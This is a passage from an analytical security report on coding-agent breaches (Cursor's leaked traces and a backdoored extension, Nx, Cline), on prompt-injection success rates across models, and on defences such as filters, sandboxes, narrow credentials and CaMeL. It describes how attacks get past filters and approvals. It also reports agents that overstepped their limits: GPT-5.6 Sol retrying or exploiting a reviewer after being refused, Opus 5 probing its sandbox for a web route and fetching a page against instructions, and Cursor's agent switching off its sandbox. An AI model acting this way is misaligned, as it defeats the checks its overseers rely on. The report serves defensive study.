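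2. The bucket held traces, which are records of past coding-agent sessions. Most were from 2025, and all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. A small number contained credentials that nobody had redacted.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor uses. These held archived source code, support emails, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
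4. On 29 October, the attacker used a credential from Cursor's internal data to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

The bucket was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change anything in it. But the traces it held contained keys to other systems, and the attacker could use any key with write access to change those systems.

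Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and less than 0.01% of customers, or fewer than 100 per million, had API credentials exposed. The low figure is a poor measure of the danger to everyone else, since a single working credential may have been enough to continue the attack.

Cursor doesn't explain how credentials from customers' sessions gave access to its own tools. Perhaps some of the sessions belonged to its staff, who presumably use Cursor too.

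### Dating the Cursor breach

Cursor does not say when the key was stolen, and Fireworks had two intrusions that month. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in the first, someone used Fireworks' internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. In the second, Inc. Russia reports, attackers entered Fireworks' development systems through an outside cloud provider and took customer data.

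| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks detects the misuse of its internal credentials |
| 23–24 October | Attackers enter Fireworks' development systems |
| Not published | The attacker copies Cursor's bucket and enters Cursor's tools |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace offers the altered extension |
| 1 November | Cursor sees and blocks the attacker's last known activity |

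Inc. Russia connects the Cursor breach with the later intrusion. The earlier one could also explain it, because Cursor's key may have been among the environment variables. The attacker got from Fireworks to the marketplace in five days if the key leaked on 24 October, but had about three weeks if it leaked in the earlier intrusion.

Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, and the company deactivated the key it had issued to Fireworks and began replacing other credentials. By then, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker had a credential that could publish extensions. Deactivating the Fireworks key could stop further copying from the bucket, but it did not disable the credentials already taken.

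### What the altered extension did

The altered extension was available for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor says at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports an independent analysis of the malware by Phorion, a macOS security firm. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before Claude Code started. It added the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys allowed to log in to the machine, then opened a connection that let the attacker reach the machine from outside. It also set itself to restart after a reboot.

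The malware sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could use these names to tell which machines were worth returning to.

The attacker could return only if the machine's SSH service was running. The malware tried to switch it on, but on macOS a faulty check often made it skip that step. According to Cursor, the step also needs administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. At most 5,000 people received the extension, and probably far fewer had a working back door. Neither Cursor nor Phorion has said how many machines the attacker logged in to.

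Phorion's analysis covers only this last part of the attack. Everything between the Fireworks key and the marketplace comes only from Cursor's own account. Cursor has an interest in presenting the incident favorably, though its account also includes embarrassing details, such as the unredacted credentials.

Phorion said it had found the malicious package on Open VSX, the public marketplace from which Cursor gets its extensions. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed reports that Open VSX was compromised, and Cursor later said that Open VSX never had the malware. The attacker changed Cursor's cached copy, so a developer would have seen the correct publisher's name on the extension. Developers are often advised to check that name to avoid fake packages in public registries, but the check would not have exposed this attack.

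Cursor's *Security notice* at first named only version 2.1.313. Its Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312. Someone who checked their version only against the original notice could have left their machine infected. Uninstalling the extension wasn't enough either, because the malware left separate scripts that kept running.

Privacy Mode kept a user's sessions out of the stolen traces, but that user could still receive malware through the extension because of credentials in someone else's session.

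### Stored sessions as a source of credentials

A coding agent's session can contain many secrets that its user never typed. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an application can't connect to its database. The agent opens the `.env` file, and the password enters the prompt. If the provider stores the session, it holds a second copy of the password, which the developer may not know about and which file permissions on the laptop don't protect.

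Cursor hasn't said how the credentials got into its traces, so this explanation is likely but not established. Users may also have pasted keys into their requests. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* advises developers not to paste secrets into coding sessions or support tickets, which is good advice but doesn't cover keys an agent finds on its own.

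UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that attackers obtained transcripts of AI chats from less than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a note-taking service that is also a Fireworks customer. The transcripts included whatever users had typed, including any passwords or keys, but not the responses from system tools. A coding-agent trace that includes tool responses can also contain the contents of configuration files and the output of commands. Leaving out those responses would make a leak less harmful, but it would also make the traces less useful for training a coding agent, which has to learn from what its tools return.

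The provider can instead remove credentials before storing the session. Cursor said that some credentials "had not been redacted", which suggests that it tried to remove them and missed some. Such misses are hard to avoid because a key may not match any known vendor's format, as with many of the keys Hush Security found on GitHub.

After the breach, Cursor added secret scanning to its code repositories and extended it to other internal data. Scanning stored data can find a key that the first filter missed, though the key may have been stored there for months by then. It also can't remove a copy that a supplier or an attacker already has.

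The stolen traces should have been less valuable because they were old. A key from a 2025 session was at least nine months old when the attacker found it. By then, only static tokens and other long-lived credentials could still have given access to anything.

Companies may have little time to react to such a leak. Fireworks told Notion about the unauthorised access on 2 November, but the incident at first seemed to involve only synthetic test data. Notion did not have a confirmed list of the stolen data until 8 November, so for six days a user with a key in one of those chats had no clear reason to replace it.

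Attackers can test a stolen key much faster than that. Infobae reports that, through October and early November, Wiz followed a wave of break-ins that hit at least 14 platforms developers use to build and host AI applications. Wiz traced two companies whose keys had leaked through one of these platforms. In both cases, the attackers first used the keys about 30 minutes after the theft, in a single request that tested keys from several organisations at once.

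One company's key at first received between 14 and 120 requests a day, then about 800,000 within 30 hours from the fourth day. The other company's key was used again after a week and received around 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz estimates the combined cost at over $100,000 at list prices. Both companies had several days to revoke their keys before most of that cost built up, if they had noticed a handful of unfamiliar requests. Wiz sells cloud security, and two cases can't show what usually happens. It found no common flaw behind the break-ins and not enough evidence to attribute them all to one group.

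### How much of this was prompt injection

Only one of the three breaches appears to have depended on a poisoned input:

| | Nx | Cline | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A pull request title that a shell ran as a command | Probably an issue that an agent read | A key that a supplier exposed |
| What the agent did | Searched victims' machines for secrets | Probably ran the attacker's package in a build job | Left credentials in its session records |
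| What the attacker published | A package that stole secrets | A package that installed another agent | An extension with a back door |
| Whether ignoring poisoned inputs would have prevented it | No | Yes, if the inferred link is correct | No |

A model that never followed instructions in an outsider's text would have blocked the attack path at Cline. At Nx, the attacker would still have stolen the token through the shell, and the script would still have copied the victims' GitHub logins. At Cursor, nothing would have changed, because the model had behaved as intended and the attacker wanted only its records.

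In both the Nx and Cline breaches, a stranger could write a short text on a public GitHub page, and an automated job with too much access acted on it. Nx's job passed the text to a shell, while Cline's passed it to an agent that could use a shell. Passing the text as data instead of code would have completely fixed Nx's job. No equivalent fix existed for Cline's, so an agent in that position needs tighter limits on what its job can reach.

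Three breaches are too few to estimate what share of attacks involves prompt injection. They may understate it, because malware in a package leaves a file that researchers can find and analyse, while a theft through an agent's authorised connection may go unnoticed. Investigators of the Cline breach knew about the weakness before the attack and could read the job's settings, but they have still only inferred one step, that the agent followed a stranger's text.

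## Which controls break the path, and what they cost

A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have prevented only one of the three breaches, the one at Cline, and no such model exists. Other controls act later in the attack path, when the agent asks permission, runs a command or uses a credential. Each has a drawback, usually that it takes up the developer's time or stops the agent from doing some task.

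### How often attacks succeed against current models

Model developers now train their models to resist poisoned inputs and publish test results. Older results no longer describe the leading models. Maloyan and Namiot report that attacks on coding editors succeeded 41% to 84% of the time in AIShellJack, a 2025 study that used malicious instruction files planted in projects.

Many of the 2026 figures come from tests by Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. The figures below give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests mix coding, tool use and computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen.

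| Test | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic, July 2026 (1,130 attacks) | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Reported by OpenAI, September 2026 (1,810 attacks) | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's public tracker, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
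| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The tracker's figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, except the one for Kimi, which is from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. According to the tracker, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A company that picks such a model to save money or keep its data in-house may therefore need stronger controls elsewhere.

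Figures from different tests aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so OpenAI's attacks were probably harder. Astra's 8.5% therefore doesn't show that it is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested competitors' models through public services that may include them.

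Even the ranking of models can depend on the attacks used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average attack success rates for single attempts: 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for its sister model Terra and 3.77% for Sol. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's tests but the least resistant in Anthropic's test. The number of attempts also differed between the two companies' tests, but that alone probably doesn't explain a complete reversal.

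One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to generate the attacks in its internal tests, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. Some of that gain may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, so the outside test is the better guide.

Other attackers may also do better than Gray Swan's. PromptArmor, which sells a defence, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, in longer tasks taken from company work. Its claim to have the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon conflicts with Gray Swan's tracker, where attacks on that model succeed 2.5% of the time.

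### What persistence adds

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three figures for an older model. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

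The real figure is lower because almost every attack fails in some situations, while attacks succeed easily in others. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chances from about one in 20 to almost two in three.

The same unevenness appears in Anthropic's separate test of coding. Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic repeated the test with a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The results below are for models that reason before they answer:

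| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with filter | Scenarios broken with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

About 45 of the 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.56%). If all 40 scenarios had been equally weak, attackers making 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 of them (40 × (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰)). They broke 13, so an attacker who happens on a weak scenario has a much better chance than 0.56%.

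The test favors the attacker because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection with each attempt. But Shade learned its attacks on earlier models and then applied them to the new ones, so an attacker who trained directly on Opus 5 might do better.

A perfect score can also mean that the test was too easy. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding test. Attacks on its successor, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios above, which suggests that the test had improved more than the model. Anthropic says its models have reached the top of most public benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer show much difference between the models.

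### Filters and labels on untrusted text

Filters inspect text before the model reads or acts on it. Anthropic's filter cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance, since such small counts are imprecise.

Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot list six detection systems that attackers supposedly got past less than 12% of the time. When other researchers tuned their attacks to each system, they got past it 78% to 93% of the time. These figures are second-hand and cover older filters, but any attacker who can run a copy of a filter can tune attacks to it in the same way.

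False alarms are the main cost. One filter in Maloyan and Namiot's survey had a false-alarm rate below 1%, which sounds low. But a single request to a coding agent can set off hundreds of tool calls. At a rate of 1% and with 300 tool results, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the filter stops the agent each time, it will interrupt almost every long task. The developer may then switch the filter off or loosen it.

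Labels mark which text came from outside. The research system StruQ gives the model instructions and data through separate channels, and reduced successful attacks to below 2% in its developers' tests. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction, and reduced successful attacks from 96% to 2%. Maloyan and Namiot, whose survey includes both results, don't treat either method as a guarantee. A label helps more when the harness acts on it, because the protection then doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, an experimental GitHub rule bars an agent from posting private data after it has read untrusted text.

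### Security instructions in the prompt

Tenet Security's warnings didn't stop agents from running commands in false error reports. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested longer, more specific instructions in *SKILLSHIELD*. They used a language model to turn known attacks, or records of an agent's earlier failures, into a list of warning signs and refusal rules. They kept up to 10,000 characters of these rules in the system prompt for the whole session.

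One test ran six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without the rules, agents carried out 67.4% of the tasks that involve running harmful code. One general set of rules reduced this to 43.6%. Rules written for a single type of attack reduced it to 14.5%, but using them requires knowing the type of attack in advance.

With general rules based on earlier failures, agents carried out 40.1% of plainly worded tasks, and rewording the tasks as a role-play raised that to 47.8%. The attackers hadn't adapted their wording to these rules, and one who did would probably succeed more often.

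Wu and colleagues tested harmful requests made by the user, so their study can't show whether such rules would have stopped the Sentry attack. In that attack, a false error report put the attacker's instructions inside a legitimate task, and they make no claim about that case.

With rules based on known attacks, the models refused only about 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether agents could still complete those tasks. With one set of general rules, the model GPT-oss refused only 0.1% of the harmful tasks but failed to finish 92.5% of them. The rules may have made it less competent instead of more careful, in which case it could fail at legitimate work too.

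### Whether a complete fix is likely

The companies that make the models don't expect training and filters to eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. It also reports that in Anthropic's best result, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards on. Those scenarios didn't test coding, where some attacks still got past the filter.

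Maloyan and Namiot quote NIST, the US standards institute, as calling prompt injection "generative AI's greatest security flaw". If training and filters can't remove the flaw, the other controls have to work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### Approval by a person

An approval prompt works well for a rare request with an obvious effect, such as deleting a database, but badly when a harmful request, such as a database query or package installation, looks like the previous hundred.

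Invariant Labs said that many users choose permanent approval, and Supabase warned that users grow tired of prompts, but neither gave a rate. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful. The developer will see a harmful request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, so even a careful person will learn to expect that approving is right and pay less attention.

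Under a narrower rule, people have fewer actions to approve. OpenAI's confirmation policy for its agents lists the actions that require approval, such as some messages and purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted bad outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised payments. The policy reduced their rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

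Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, so the policy made no clear difference to leaks. The policy relies on the model to identify which actions need approval, and the model may miss private data in a routine-looking message. The tests also didn't include an attacker. Someone who can steer the model could try to get it to treat an action as one that doesn't need approval.

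### Approval by a second model

To reduce interruptions, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review use a second model to judge actions. Auto-review reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. Auto mode combines a filter on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently.

That would help a great deal if the layers failed independently. If each missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both (0.05 × 0.05). But an attack that looks like ordinary work can get past both for the same reason, and the combined miss rate could then be close to 5%. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that no attacks succeeded in an Anthropic-commissioned test of auto mode, while an outside researcher's targeted attack succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time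 in a small sample.

A refusal must also withstand the agent's own attempts to get around it. When Auto-review blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of OpenAI's tests, mostly by requesting something very similar. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around Auto-review's decisions, but when it met an ordinary barrier, such as an "access denied" error, it looked for a way around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol.

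These tests didn't involve an attacker either. The agents were trying to finish their work, so a developer can't assume that an agent will stop when it is denied permission. If another credential on the machine gives access to the same system, the agent may find and use it.

### Sandboxes for files and network access

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits even if the model, the reviewer and the user have all approved the command.

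Anthropic recorded an example during internal use of an early version of Opus 5. The model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method that had worked for another model in some training environments. The request failed only because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness. In another case, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a shell command although its instructions clearly forbade it. Such attempts occurred in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

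The Sentry attack shows what a well-configured sandbox would do after the agent has accepted the false advice:

1. The agent requests the command, and the harness starts it inside the sandbox.
2. The command tries to download the attacker's package. The sandbox blocks this unless the package registry is on the list of permitted addresses, as it often will be.
3. The package looks for cloud keys in the home directory. The sandbox refuses if a rule covers that folder.
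4. The package reads its environment variables. File rules don't help here, so the harness must have removed any secrets beforehand.
5. The package tries to send its findings to the attacker. The sandbox refuses because the address isn't on the list.

The default settings of Codex and Claude Code provide only part of this, and users of both must add rules to protect particular secrets. A sandbox is a firm limit only if the agent cannot switch it off. In one of Forever Security's tests, Cursor's agent switched off its sandbox.

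Secrets can also leave through any permitted address. A developer who allows connections to GitHub so that the agent can fetch code may also let it upload secrets there, as the Nx malware did using its victims' own accounts. Stricter limits prevent this but also stop the agent from installing packages or reading current documentation. In return for these restrictions, the developer has fewer approval prompts to answer, because accidental damage stays inside the sandbox.

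It is also hard to know how strict the limits should be because, as Li and colleagues point out, skills don't have to declare what they need. ChatGPT's plug-ins, introduced in 2023, had to declare their permitted operations and ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. They were safer by design, but few people used them, partly because writing one took programming skill and they couldn't handle complicated workflows. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

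A sandbox around shell commands does not restrict tools that run elsewhere. Supabase's server would still have run the query on the token table, and GitHub's server would still have opened the pull request.

### Credentials with less power

If the agent's credential doesn't permit an action, the service refuses it no matter what the model has read. A support role without access to the token table would have stopped the Supabase theft, and a token limited to one repository would have stopped the GitHub theft. Read-only access also prevents the agent from deleting anything or leaking data by writing to that service.

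The main drawback of giving each task its own credential is the administrative work. Someone has to work out what each task requires, create the credential and replace it when the task changes. The OAuth rules let a client request more scope as it goes along, which saves this work but lets permissions accumulate.

The keys that the attacker found in Cursor's sessions from 2025 would have been useless if they had expired after a day. But even a one-hour token would have worked for the attackers' first requests in the two key thefts that Wiz traced, though it would have expired days before the heavy use that caused most of the cost.

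### A broker that keeps the key

A credential broker lets the agent use a key without seeing it. For a reply to a support ticket, it would work like this:

1. The developer stores the ticketing key with the broker, which runs under a different account or on another machine.
2. The agent asks the broker to post a reply on ticket 102.
3. The broker checks whether its rules allow this, attaches the key and sends the request to the ticketing service.
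4. The broker returns the result without the key.

If a broker keeps the key away from the agent, a poisoned ticket can't get the agent to reveal it, and the key can't end up in a stored session. The most common leak that Chen and colleagues found in skills was a script printing the user's key into the prompt. A broker would prevent this too, because the script wouldn't have the key.

Running the broker under a separate account matters because if it runs under the developer's own account and keeps its keys in an ordinary file, the agent can often read that file directly.

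A broker protects the key but not necessarily the data. If its rules allow the agent to query any table and post any reply, Ben's ticket can still lead the agent to copy Carl's payment token into a reply. To prevent this, the broker needs rules about the content or destination of each request, and somebody has to write them for every service. The broker also holds many keys, which makes it an attractive target.

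### Separate contexts and CaMeL

The remaining approach, which critics of Supabase's warnings proposed, is to keep untrusted text away from any model that can do something dangerous. CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind. One model receives only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before every tool call.

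Suppose a developer asks for the category of each new support ticket. The first model writes a program that fetches the tickets, has the second model choose a category for each, and prints the list. Ben's ticket contains instructions to read the token table, but the program has no such step, and the model that reads the ticket can't add one. The design controls which actions happen and where data may go, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true, so Ben can still get the wrong category by lying about his problem.

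According to Maloyan and Namiot, CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with provable security. An unprotected agent also fails some tasks, so CaMeL's design doesn't explain all of the remaining 23%. The proof covers only the rules that someone has written, so CaMeL will permit private data in a ticket reply if the rules allow it.

Strict separation could make a coding agent less useful than that figure suggests. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly office work, such as handling email and bank payments, where the steps are often clear from the request. In debugging, the agent usually can't plan its next step until it has read the error message. If that message comes from a stranger, strict separation prevents the agent from using it to plan that step.

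Developers can get part of the benefit without a new kind of agent by using separate sessions. One session reads tickets and has access only to the ticketing system, while another works on the code and never reads tickets. The sessions need separate accounts or containers, or the ticket session could read the SSH key on the disk or leave an instruction file for the coding session to load.

### What the controls remove from the 72 routes

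The agent in the earlier example had 3 sources of outside text, 6 secrets and 4 exits, which gave 72 possible routes for theft. The controls change the count as follows:

| Change | Calculation | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 6 × 4 | 72 |
| Block replies on tickets | 3 × 6 × 3 | 54 |
| Put 3 secrets out of the agent's reach | 3 × 3 × 4 | 36 |
| Do both | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| Handle tickets in a separate session | (1 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 5 × 3) | 31 |
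| Block all exits | 3 × 6 × 0 | 0 |

Using a separate session for ticketing removes the 41 routes that combined part of the ticketing connection with something else, even though it removes no source, secret or exit. The developer can still answer tickets and write code, but has to transfer information between the sessions by hand. Pasting a whole ticket into the coding session would bring the attacker's text with it.

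The table omits training and filters because they make each route less likely to work but don't remove any. They are still worth having, particularly for routes the developer needs to keep open.

Blocking all exits prevents theft but not damage. If the agent can still delete a branch and change the build script, each of the 3 sources could lead it to do either, which leaves 3 × 2 = 6 routes for sabotage. Read-only access would remove those too. With both controls, the agent can safely examine a suspicious project but can't fix anything in it.

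### The controls applied to the earlier cases

The table below shows how each control would have affected the cases as they happened, assuming it was set up correctly and as strictly as the developer's task allowed. "Stops" means the control breaks the path, and "narrows" means it makes success less likely or reduces what the attacker gets. The ratings are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has rerun all these attacks with each control in place.

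| Case | Model training and filters | Approval of each action | Sandbox for commands | Narrow or short-lived credentials | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase ticket | Narrows | Narrows | No effect | Stops | Stops |
| GitHub issue | Narrows | Narrows | No effect | Stops | Stops |
| Jira ticket that reaches a laptop | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Jira service-desk ticket | Narrows | Narrows | No effect | Narrows | Narrows |
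| False Sentry error | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| MCP server in project settings | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows | No effect |
| Setup script that fetches a command | No effect | Narrows | Stops | Narrows | No effect |
| `AGENTS.md` in Downloads | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | No effect |
| Fake MCP server from GitHub | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows | No effect |
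| Nx malware | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows | No effect |
| Cline's sorting job | Narrows | No effect, because nobody was present | Narrows | Narrows | Stops |
| Cursor breach | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrows | No effect |

Credential controls are the only ones that help in every case, since almost every attacker wanted to use the victim's access somewhere else. But they rarely stop an attack alone, because a developer's machine has to hold some working credentials, and malware running there can use them while they remain valid.

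In four of the cases, the attacker's code arrived as ordinary software or through a settings file, and controls on the model and its commands had no effect. The useful protections for these cases act earlier. The developer can check what a project or package will start, or run the whole agent, including its MCP servers, in a container or virtual machine that holds no valuable keys. Isolating the whole agent takes more effort than sandboxing shell commands, because the developer has to set up the project and its tools again inside the isolated environment.

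Separate contexts stop the attack in the three cases where the task required only a list or a label. They protect less when the agent has to work with the details of a stranger's report, as with the Sentry errors. Cline could have separated the contexts with almost no loss of functionality, because sorting issues only requires returning a category from a fixed list, which can be done without a shell.
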